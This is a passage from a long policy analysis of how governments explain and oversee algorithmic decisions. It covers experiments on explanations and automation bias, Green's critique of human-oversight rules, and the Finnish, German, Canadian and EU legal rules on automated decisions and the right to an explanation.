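Feature attributions may also be the wrong tool for catching errors. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared them with counterfactual explanations in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* They recruited 559 people in the US through MTurk and asked them to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 real defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile. Others also saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of four explanations.

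The counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the defendant's profile that would have changed the rating from high risk to low risk or the reverse. In the diverse version, any of the model's six inputs could change, while the selective version changed only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge. The complete feature attribution listed the factors that raised or lowered the score, in order of importance. The selective one gave only the most important factor that raised the score and the most important one that lowered it.

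The researchers scored each estimate with the formula 1 − (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the estimated probability that the person would offend and *o* is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. An estimate of 70% scores 0.91 if the defendant offends and 0.51 if he doesn't. The model alone averaged 0.80, and people without it averaged about 0.71. The table shows the scores of people who had the model's help, and how much of the gap between unaided people and the model they closed.

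| What participants saw besides the profile | Average score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Complete feature attribution | 0.76 | 54% |
| Selective feature attribution | 0.75 | 47% |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

The risk score helped, but none of the explanations improved on it. Every group also did worse than the model alone.

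Only the participants who saw diverse counterfactuals had an opinion of the model's accuracy that matched how accurate it had been on their cases. Diverse counterfactuals were also the only explanation here that led to better estimates than the bare score when the model was wrong. Participants who saw complete feature attribution could tell whether the model had been fair, in the sense of wrongly rating black and white defendants as high risk equally often. Yet even they did not rely on the model less when it was unfair.

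Counterfactuals may help people notice a wrong score because a set of altered profiles can show that the result depends on a small difference, and such results deserve a second look. One participant commented that they usually lowered their estimate if a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score.

This finding needs confirmation before an authority relies on it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested several explanations on many measures, and with that many comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. Participants also complained that some altered profiles were irrelevant, with implausible numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. In every group, participants lowered the scores of black defendants more than those of white defendants, apparently because some had heard that such algorithms are biased. This difference was largest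 in the group shown diverse counterfactuals. The adjustments may sometimes have been right, but they had little to do with the individual defendant.

### What officials do with a bare score

The quality of explanations would hardly matter if officials followed software blindly. The fear that they do comes largely from aviation and health care, where experiments have found automation bias. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used three Dutch experiments to test whether the same bias occurs in public decisions. The scores in these experiments came without any explanation.

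Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human experts had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows how many chose to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score.

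| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the experts about equally often, but civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. Nearly everyone preferred the written evaluation. The civil servants took part just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was small and not significant. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been a reaction to the news, and it could fade.

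The experiment had no right answer, so these figures do not prove that officials are good overseers. If the score was 95% accurate, the nine in ten who ignored it may have dismissed the wrong teacher. The conflict between the score and the evaluation was also hard to miss, since they appeared next to each other in a three-row table. Officials at work often have to look for contrary evidence, and automation bias may consist largely of failing to do so.

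The second experiment also tested whether people follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when her name was typically Dutch. This happened whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The evidence is rather weak because the difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test. A year later, the civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0% against 8.3%).

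Records of real decisions also suggest that officials use algorithmic advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Stevenson (2018) of courts in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but the effect had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black defendant. Officials may accept every score, but they may also override scores in ways that bring back the bias the scores were supposed to remove. An authority will not see this unless it counts overrides by group.

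### Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws and guidelines respond to worries about government algorithms by requiring that a person stay involved. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can recognise and correct bad results. He argues that the policies also do harm. They let governments present faulty or controversial algorithms as safe on the grounds that an official makes the final decision, and they shift blame for an algorithm's mistakes from the people who chose and built it to the official who uses it.

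Green's remedy is to require an authority, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan. This keeps human control but moves much of it to an earlier point, when people can still refuse the system.

The experiments above support much of Green's argument about ability. The counsellors' overrides were mostly wrong, the people who classified biographies could not tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the participants who assessed defendants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Green and Chen had found much the same in earlier experiments on defendants and loans. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that neither explanations nor feedback improved participants' performance in those experiments.

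Other evidence seems to point the other way. People who saw the defendants' risk scores did better than people who did not. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), Grimon and Mills randomised whether child-protection workers had access to a risk score when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate in real cases. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when workers had access to the score, but the trial did not test the effect of explaining it.

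Results like these are a good reason to give officials scores, but Green asked a different question. A score can help by alerting a worker to a family she would otherwise have passed over, and it could do so even if she never noticed a wrong score. To test her as an overseer, researchers would have to compare her final decisions with what the software would have done alone, and look separately at the cases it got wrong. The experiment on defendants allowed both comparisons, and people with the score performed between unaided people and the model.

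That experiment was a hard test for human judgement, however, because the profile contained the model's six inputs plus the defendant's race and gender, which left participants with almost nothing to add. Officials often have information that the software lacks. Joan Hill's assessor in Australia, for example, knew that Joan's daughter was about to move away, which the algorithm could not have worked out from averages. The Dutch school-board experiments suggest that people do use this kind of separate evidence when they have it. Green's conclusion about ability therefore seems sound for officials who have only the software's inputs, but too broad if it covers every official.

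His claim that oversight rules make bad systems look legitimate is harder to test in an experiment, but the cases in this field fit it fairly well. Dutch tax officials reviewed the high-scoring childcare claims by hand, which did not protect the parents. In Australia a delegate formally approves each level of funding but is not allowed to change it. American participants rated an official who usually relies on an algorithm about as fair as one who decides alone, so a nominal human role may reassure the public more than it should. None of this proves that governments would have hesitated to use these systems without a human in the process, since they might have automated the decisions completely.

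The argument also doesn't justify Australia's ban on overrides. If officials are poor at catching errors on average, an authority should not rely on them alone for protection, but it can still let them act when they do see an error. Green asks for evidence, and some of it would be easy to collect. Amsterdam could have mixed a few dozen files with known mistakes into its officers' ordinary work, shown half the officers the reasons for each flag, and counted how many mistakes each group caught and how many correct results it overturned.

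## Finland, Germany and Canada: laws that sort which decisions may be automated

If officials are unreliable at catching software's errors, it matters which cases reach them. Some countries settle this with general rules. Finland and Germany sort decisions mainly by discretion, and let software decide alone only where the individual case requires no judgement. Canada's federal government sorts them by impact, and requires a human decision where a mistake could do serious harm. The amount of judgement a decision requires doesn't determine how much harm a mistake could do, so these rules can lead to opposite results for the same decision.

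### Finland: rules written in advance

Finnish authorities automated many decisions before any general law covered the practice. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Parliament approved a reform in February 2023. According to *Automated decision-making*, a notice by the pension insurer Varma, the reform took effect that May, and systems already in use had another 18 months to comply.

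The reform added chapter 8b to the Administrative Procedure Act. The chapter sets the conditions for automation, requires a legal remedy, and obliges authorities to tell people that software decided their case, according to Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support*. Under section 53e, a decision is automated if software makes the decision that ends the case and no person checks and approves it. An authority may automate a decision only if the case raises nothing that needs individual judgement, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, says the responsible officer verifies and approves those matters in advance.

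In Marta Lind's city, software could therefore apply the three conditions of the parking by-law on its own. An official would have to decide whether a refusal would cause hardship to the woman who drives in every evening to look after her father. If the official found that it would, the software could then issue the permit.

The software's rules must come from the applicable law and from officials' prior consideration of it. This excludes models that derive their rules from past cases, even if people can read those rules. A Finnish authority could not, for example, use the readable curves of Amsterdam's Smart Check to refuse welfare automatically, because no statute assigns points to a third address. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, described the bill's scope as limited to "rule-based" and fully automated decisions.

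Finland thus gets a good deal of explainability without explicitly requiring it, because such software records the rules it applied, and that record supplies most of a statement of reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act's general duty to give reasons also applies whether an official or software made the decision.

The Act on Information Management in Public Administration adds duties for the system as a whole. The authority must document the rules and who is responsible for them, test the process before using it, monitor its quality and deal with errors. It must also take a formal decision to introduce the automation. The Legal Register Centre, an agency of the justice ministry, explains in *Automated decision-making* that this decision states the grounds for automating and the laws that apply. Someone has therefore approved the rules used to refuse Marta's application, even though nobody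 looked at the application itself.

None of this would have kept Marta from being refused, because even correctly coded and tested software would have read the outdated address. But the review would help her. An authority must offer it free of charge if it wants to automate decisions about individuals.

Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has used software even to grant requests for review, but an official must issue any decision that refuses a request or departs from what the customer asked for. This division seems sensible because a mistaken approval may cost the state money, but it does not leave anyone refused twice by software without an explanation.

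The Finnish test has two weaknesses. First, an authority judges for itself, in advance, whether a type of case needs individual judgement. Marta's city might write three criteria for hardship and automate the hardship clause as well. Whether that was lawful would probably remain unclear until someone challenged it. Second, Chapter 8b covers only decisions that no person approves. Neither Australia's home-care assessments nor the Dutch childcare checks would count as automated under section 53e, because officials formally made the decisions.

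Since July 2018, a single sentence in section 28 of Sweden's Administration Act has allowed decisions to be made by one official, by several officials together, or automatically. The section does not mention discretion or require anyone to write the rules beforehand. However, the Act also requires authorities to give reasons for most decisions that appreciably affect someone, including the rules applied and the decisive facts. An authority that used an opaque model would have trouble giving these reasons, so this duty may indirectly limit automation. But a Swedish authority might discover this limit only after building a system and losing a case, whereas a Finnish authority has to address the problem before it starts.

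### Germany: no discretion, and random checks for tax returns

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, sets two conditions for a fully automated decision. A legal provision must permit automation in that field, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is room to judge how a vague legal concept applies, as when an examiner decides whether an answer is adequate. Courts review such judgements only in part. The first condition makes German law stricter than Finnish law, since an authority cannot automate a decision merely because it is simple.

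Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how national legal systems would treat two invented cases. It reports that Catalonia and Andalusia in Spain also allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion, and that machines in Estonia have mostly handled less important tasks and do not exercise discretion.

German law also makes some provision for people whose circumstances do not fit the form. Under section 24 of the Act, an authority that uses automatic systems must consider relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automatic procedure would have missed them. The night nurse who needs a parking permit because she has no bus home could rely on this rule if the city gave her somewhere to explain her situation.

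German law requires less explanation for automated decisions than for others. Section 39 lets an authority omit reasons if it issues similar decisions in large numbers or uses automatic systems, and if the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. The exception goes back to the 1970s, when computers mainly printed standard notices. A refusal like Marta's surely calls for reasons. But the authority decides that first, and a person who receives no reasons will find it hard to argue that they were needed.

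In Germany, section 155 of the tax code allows tax offices to assess income tax entirely by software unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can provide that reason themselves by writing in a free-text field on the return. For example, if a translator uses the field to explain that she is claiming an unusually expensive chair because of a back injury, an official has to read her explanation. Few systems let the person concerned choose human involvement before the decision, and doing so creates little work for the tax office when most people have nothing to add.

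Software also looks for returns that need an official. Section 88(5) of the tax code calls this a risk management system and sets four minimum requirements:

- The system must select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the matters that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select cases for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its aims.

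The random checks are the most valuable of these for human control. If officials examine only flagged returns, they learn how often the flags are correct but nothing about the returns the system passed. Fully examining randomly chosen returns can uncover errors that nobody thought to look for, including errors that cost the taxpayer money. It also guards against the risk, familiar from the Dutch childcare model, that a system is trained on cases it selected itself. However, the tax code does not specify how many random checks are sufficient, and a small sample will miss rare errors.

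Officials also have more power to select cases than Australia's assessors do. A tax official who finds a return odd can take it out of the automatic procedure and decide it herself, without needing to know how the software rated it.

The same subsection forbids the authorities to publish details of the system if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Secrecy is easy to defend for thresholds, because if everyone knew that the software passed travel expenses below €1,000, many people would claim €990. The case for secrecy is weaker for the list of inputs, since knowing that a system uses nationality, for example, would not help anyone cheat.

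Secrecy does less harm here than it would for a refused benefit, because the hidden rules only determine whom officials check. The translator can compare her tax assessment with her return line by line and contest the amount for free, without knowing why the software did or did not flag her. But only someone with access to the overall figures could tell whether it flagged translators far more often than other people, and the tax code leaves evaluation of the software to the tax authorities.

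### Canada: a score for impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is an instruction to federal departments rather than an act of parliament. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, issued it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support a decision as well as systems that make one. It would therefore have applied to both the Dutch and the Australian systems that fall outside Finland's chapter 8b. But it has a large gap because the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's biggest users of such software, is exempt, as the consultancy Button notes in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

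A department has to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it begins to design a system and again before using it. According to Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Suppose a department wants software to stop a family's housing benefit when its income passes a fixed limit. It might score the risks like this:

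| Area | Maximum | Housing benefit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 97 |

The department then expresses its total as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, up to 75 per cent Level III, and anything higher Level IV. A total of 97 is 57 per cent, which makes the housing system Level III. But if the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk (80 per cent), it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. That leaves 82 points, or 49 per cent, and puts the system in Level II.

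The difference matters because a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. The points for reducing risk come from measures such as consultation, data quality, privacy and a procedure for challenging decisions. These are worth having, but they would not stop a wrong decision in April from costing a family the money for that month's rent.

The weights are also odd for a test of impact, because questions about data can add more points than questions about what the decision does to people. A system that scored the maximum for both its impact and its type of decision would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. A simple program that uses little data could therefore make serious decisions without an official. The department also scores itself and, under the instructions, must choose the lowest-scoring answer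 whenever it does not know the answer. A department that knows little about its system may therefore have lighter duties than one that has investigated its system thoroughly.

The table below shows the main duties at each level in the April 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published online | Individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action, plus a published general one | As Level II | As Level II |
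| Human involvement | None required | None required | Humans take part at set points and make the final decision | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Testing | Test data and model for bias before launch, then monitor results | As Level I | As Level I | As Level I |

A department can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, it must also tell people how to challenge a decision.

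The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and stronger testing and monitoring among the changes. Button gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply. The amended Directive keeps the basic scheme. In the government's 2026 description of the questionnaire, human involvement and peer review still increase with the level, while testing, monitoring and ways to challenge a decision apply at every level. Guidance on peer review from the Government of Canada (2025) asks for at least one expert at Levels II and III.

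The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), shows in more detail what officials wanted to change, although the adopted wording may differ. Departments would have to record complaints and overrides and use them to find and correct faults. Australia's health department gave up this information when it restricted overrides. Departments would also have to test systems for accuracy as well as bias. At Levels I and II, software could still make decisions without human involvement, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override those decisions. The draft also removed a duty to release source code that the government owns, so a Canadian group like Civio could no longer have relied on that duty to argue for release, an argument Civio won in Spain after seven years in court.

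### Explanation where no official takes part

The Canadian scheme only partly ties stricter explanation requirements to less involvement by officials. Software may decide alone at both Level I and Level II. Anyone refused at Level II must receive an individual explanation, but at Level I a published description of common results is enough unless another law requires more.

If Marta's parking permit came under Level I, she could read on a website that the software checks the vehicle register. That might make her suspicious, but only an individual letter would show her that the register still lists 14 Mill Street. Using the website instead of a letter saves the city little, because software that has just compared the two addresses can print them at almost no cost. Weaker explanations at low stakes are easier to justify for learned models, which take additional work to explain.

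Under the 2024 draft, departments should give refused applicants "the reason or justification" for the decision, which the draft describes largely as an account of how the system reached its output, such as its decision tree or the weights of certain factors. A list of weights could meet this standard without justifying the decision, whereas a rule trace could do both. Finland avoids the problem for automated decisions by excluding learned models. Canada allows them, so it depends much more on what departments understand by a meaningful explanation. According to Button, the Directive's own reviews have criticised that term as vague.

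### Visitor visas: software that only approves

Canada's immigration department has used a machine-learning model since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications, at first from China and India and later from other countries. The model combines rules written by experienced officers with rules that a program derived from past decisions. To get a visa, an applicant must be eligible, which mostly means that an officer believes she will leave when her stay ends. She must also be admissible, which depends on matters such as crime and security.

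Suppose Meera Rao applies to visit her son in Toronto. She has been to Canada twice and went home on time. The system can approve her eligibility by itself, and an officer then checks only whether she is admissible before making the final decision. Her neighbour Anil has never travelled abroad, so an officer assesses his whole application. The system does not refuse applications or recommend refusal. The department says officers do not see the rules that sorted an application, so that the sorting does not influence them.

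The department's published assessment put the system at Level II. The Directive would therefore allow fully automated decisions, so the department involves officers more than it has to. The department must still have an expert review the system and give every refused applicant an explanation.

Keeping the rules from officers is a reasonable precaution against automation bias, and the trial with employment counsellors suggests that a short list of factors might not have helped them anyway. But software that can only approve applications can still disadvantage some applicants. Suppose that applicants from two regions are equally likely to go home on time, and that officers refuse 30 per cent of the applications they assess from either region. If the model approves the eligibility of 60 in every 100 applicants from the first region and 20 in every 100 from the second, officers will refuse 12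 of every 100 applicants from the first region and 24 of every 100 from the second.

Anil could not learn this from his refusal letter, which would give the officer's reasons for doubting that he would leave. Those reasons might be adequate. Someone would have to compare approval rates by region and have officers review some of the applications the model would have approved, to see how many they would refuse. The German tax code requires a check of this kind.

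Canadian courts have focused on the officer's decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, a tool that shows officers applicants' details in a spreadsheet and helps them write up their decisions. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, even if the software had helped. The test was whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record and the reasons, and the use of artificial intelligence did not change that. The case was not about the visa model, but the same approach would presumably apply to an officer who refused Anil.

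This approach can correct some wrong refusals. The court accepts short reasons from visa officers, who handle very large numbers of applications, but it has set aside refusals that ignored important evidence. If Anil had submitted proof that he owns a business and supports two children in Pune, and the officer had mentioned neither, he would have a fair chance of getting the refusal set aside. The court could do this without knowing anything about the model, so his case would not show whether the model sends too many people like him to officers.

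### One housing benefit, two answers

Sorting decisions by discretion and sorting them by impact can lead to very different rules for the housing benefit with a fixed income limit. Suppose an employer reports a mother's March pay twice by mistake. Her recorded income exceeds the limit, and the software stops her benefit in April. A Finnish authority could automate this decision because it involves no discretion. A separate provision in German social law would also allow automation, unless there was reason for an official to handle the case. Under the Canadian Directive, an official would have to make the final decision if the system scored as Level III.

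The Canadian answer is useful because an official can question the income figure, even though she has no more freedom than the software to pay a family whose income is above the limit. If a salary doubles for one month and arrives as two identical payments from the same employer, she has an obvious reason to phone and check. The Finnish and German test is whether the *rule* leaves room for judgement, but with this benefit, establishing the *facts* may need judgement even when applying the rule does not.

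One of Conticelli's two invented cases, based on a real Dutch one, raises the same difficulty. A restaurant owner applies on a government platform for a bonus to offset her losses from the pandemic. The platform applies fixed criteria, displays a message that she is ineligible, and does not let her correct or resubmit her application. It gives no reason, so she cannot tell whether a mistake on the form caused the refusal. Conticelli expects that a court or authority would probably have to review a refusal made without reasons or a hearing, but the absence of discretion did not prevent such a refusal.

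The Canadian method has the opposite weakness. Because the overall score is moderate, it allows a learned model to approve Meera's eligibility, even though whether she will go home is a matter of judgement. This seems defensible as long as the software only approves people and an officer assesses everyone else. But Level II would also allow the department to let the model refuse people, and an applicant could then lose a visit to a dying parent because of a pattern in other people's applications. Finland would forbid that automated refusal even if its score were low.

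An official would help the mother mainly before her payment stops. A free review in Finland would find the duplicate pay report, but perhaps only after she had missed the rent. Preventing this would not require an official to examine every stopped benefit. The authority could have the software hold back any case in which income suddenly doubles, and send her a letter showing the two March payments, from which she would know at once that one was wrong.

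## European law on explanation and human review, and whether language models can meet it

Finland and Germany had to write their rules on automation within the limits of European Union law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the decisions that software may make alone and gives people a right to learn how it made them. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems in fields that legislators considered risky. Neither law mentions decision letters written by a language model, but the Dutch data protection authority drafted guidance on them in 2026.

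### When the GDPR lets software decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

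Public authorities nearly always need a law that permits them to automate decisions, such as Finland's chapter 8b or section 155 of the German tax code. They can rarely rely on consent, because someone who needs a benefit can hardly refuse.

The article also grants the rights to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but its text attaches these rights only to decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that permits automation need only contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The Court has closed most of this gap by holding that such measures must include at least the same three rights. However, nearly two in five of the 1,480 residents surveyed by the Dutch authority did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

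Article 22 has no exemption for small matters. If software refuses Marta Lind a parking permit, the refusal determines what she is legally entitled to, so it has a legal effect.

The right to an explanation is mainly in other articles. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision even if they don't ask for it, and Article 15 lets them request it. The organisation has a month to answer a request, or up to three if the matter is complex. In the Netherlands, Marta would have six weeks to object to the refusal, so she might have to object before she knew what had gone wrong. The city could avoid this by putting the explanation in the refusal letter.

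In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The proposed Article 22 would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. According to a report by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026), experts told rapporteurs of the Dutch Senate that the changes to the safeguards went beyond the technical adjustments for which omnibus laws are intended. Article 22 and the right to information were still unchanged when the rapporteurs wrote in May 2026.

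The change on contracts would make little difference to authorities, since they rely on statutes. Another part of the proposal could matter more to people like Marta, because it would let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Someone who asks how software reached a refusal usually wants to win an appeal, which could be treated as such a purpose.

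### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

An authority might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted different factors. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

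If the Court had agreed, the applicant might never have got an explanation. The bank that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Dutch government noted in a letter that this remains true when a human makes the final decision (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

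The judgment would fit a European version of Australia's home-care assessments almost perfectly, because the delegate who formally approves Joan Hill's funding has to accept the level the algorithm sets. Where officials are free to override the software, it is less clear how much reliance is too much. A low override rate could mean that officials approve everything unread, or that the software is nearly always right. The Dutch authority's guidance on human intervention therefore covers working conditions too. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), officials should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, have real power to override the algorithm, and have a manageable workload.

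The judgment also left doubts about software that only selects people for a check, as the Dutch childcare model did. The state's lawyers warned the Dutch government that the few existing rulings did not clearly settle the question, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set conditions for automated risk selection without a specific law in a letter to the tax administration. An organisation that uses it must have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and must keep checking for it. These conditions are sensible because Amsterdam's officials could read Smart Check's curves but had to count its errors to find the bias.

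### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

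That is a counterfactual explanation. The judgment does not settle which counterfactual an organisation should give when several are true, as with Marta's unpaid fines and mismatched addresses. An explanation that also listed the data used would protect her better, because she would see the outdated address.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information that would endanger a trade secret. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about BOSCO's source code, although under a transparency act. A city that buys its software therefore cannot refuse every explanation by citing its contract with the supplier. But few people will go to a regulator over a parking permit, so a weak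 claim of secrecy may still succeed in practice.

### The AI Act: oversight and a second right to explanation

The GDPR looks at how a decision was made. The AI Act looks mainly at what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and several concern public administration:

- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them;
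- admitting people to schools and universities;
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include parking permits or most other small permits. The Act's preamble also excludes the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category. A system with a listed use can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents, or improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

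The Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. BOSCO would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although it decides on help for poor households. The table applies both laws to several systems as if each ran in the EU after the high-risk duties take effect. Courts have not tested most of these classifications.

| System | Automated decision under the GDPR? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
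|---|---|---|
| Coded rules refuse a parking permit | Yes | No |
| A learned risk score refuses a parking permit | Yes | No |
| Coded rules decide on an electricity discount, as in Spain | Yes | Probably not |
| A statistical formula sets home-care funding and officials must follow it, as in Australia | Almost certainly | Probably |
| A learned model flags welfare applications for investigation, as in Amsterdam | Depends on how officials use the flag | Probably |
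| Coded rules assess a tax return, as in Germany | Yes | No |

For low-sensitivity decisions, then, people must rely mostly on the GDPR and on national administrative law.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. A ban on overrides like Australia's would be hard to reconcile with this. But the article cannot ensure that officials oversee systems well. The employment counsellors who saw explanations could override the model, yet their decisions on high-risk cases got worse.

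Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use such a system. A public authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is a short minimum, since a family may discover much later that an authority wrongly reduced its benefit. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the authority must tell them.

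Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation even when an official made the decision, provided the official relied on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

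Suppose Amsterdam had refused Nadia Visser's welfare application after Smart Check flagged it. The city might tell her that a model had selected her application for investigation, and that an official refused it because she had not reported a savings account. That would probably satisfy Article 86 without showing her any of the model's curves. She could dispute the finding about the savings account, but would not learn why the model selected her application. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the consumer federation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act, and calls for EU guidelines that link explanations to redress.

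The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed those for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on Annex III, so it can help almost no one before then. From that date, many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. HCC's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* reports that the Dutch authority is running a pilot to help them prepare.

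### The Dutch draft on opaque models

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. The draft covers public and private organisations. It distinguishes a general explanation, which people should normally get before a decision, from a specific explanation of their own case. The specific explanation must cover the data used, the essential steps and weights of the algorithm, and how the data relate to the outcome.

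The draft gives "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of an explanation to avoid. Its better version tells the applicant that the size of the requested loan was the most important factor. Citing an Amsterdam court, the draft also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", since an applicant learns very little from reading that her income "may" have mattered. According to Hogan Lovells, the authority also recommends giving a short overview first, with further detail for those who want it.

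In a Finnish case described in the draft, software rejected a man's loan application, and he asked for an explanation. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not change either fact, but this specific explanation gave him strong evidence of discrimination.

How much an organisation can explain depends on its model. The authority calls small rule-based systems and small decision trees insightful. Its example is a formula that predicts a house price as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre, which anyone can check with a calculator. Larger models may need explanation techniques, such as feature attributions or counterfactuals. The draft cites an interdisciplinary study that found none of these techniques complete enough to let a person check the decision, so organisations may have to add information.

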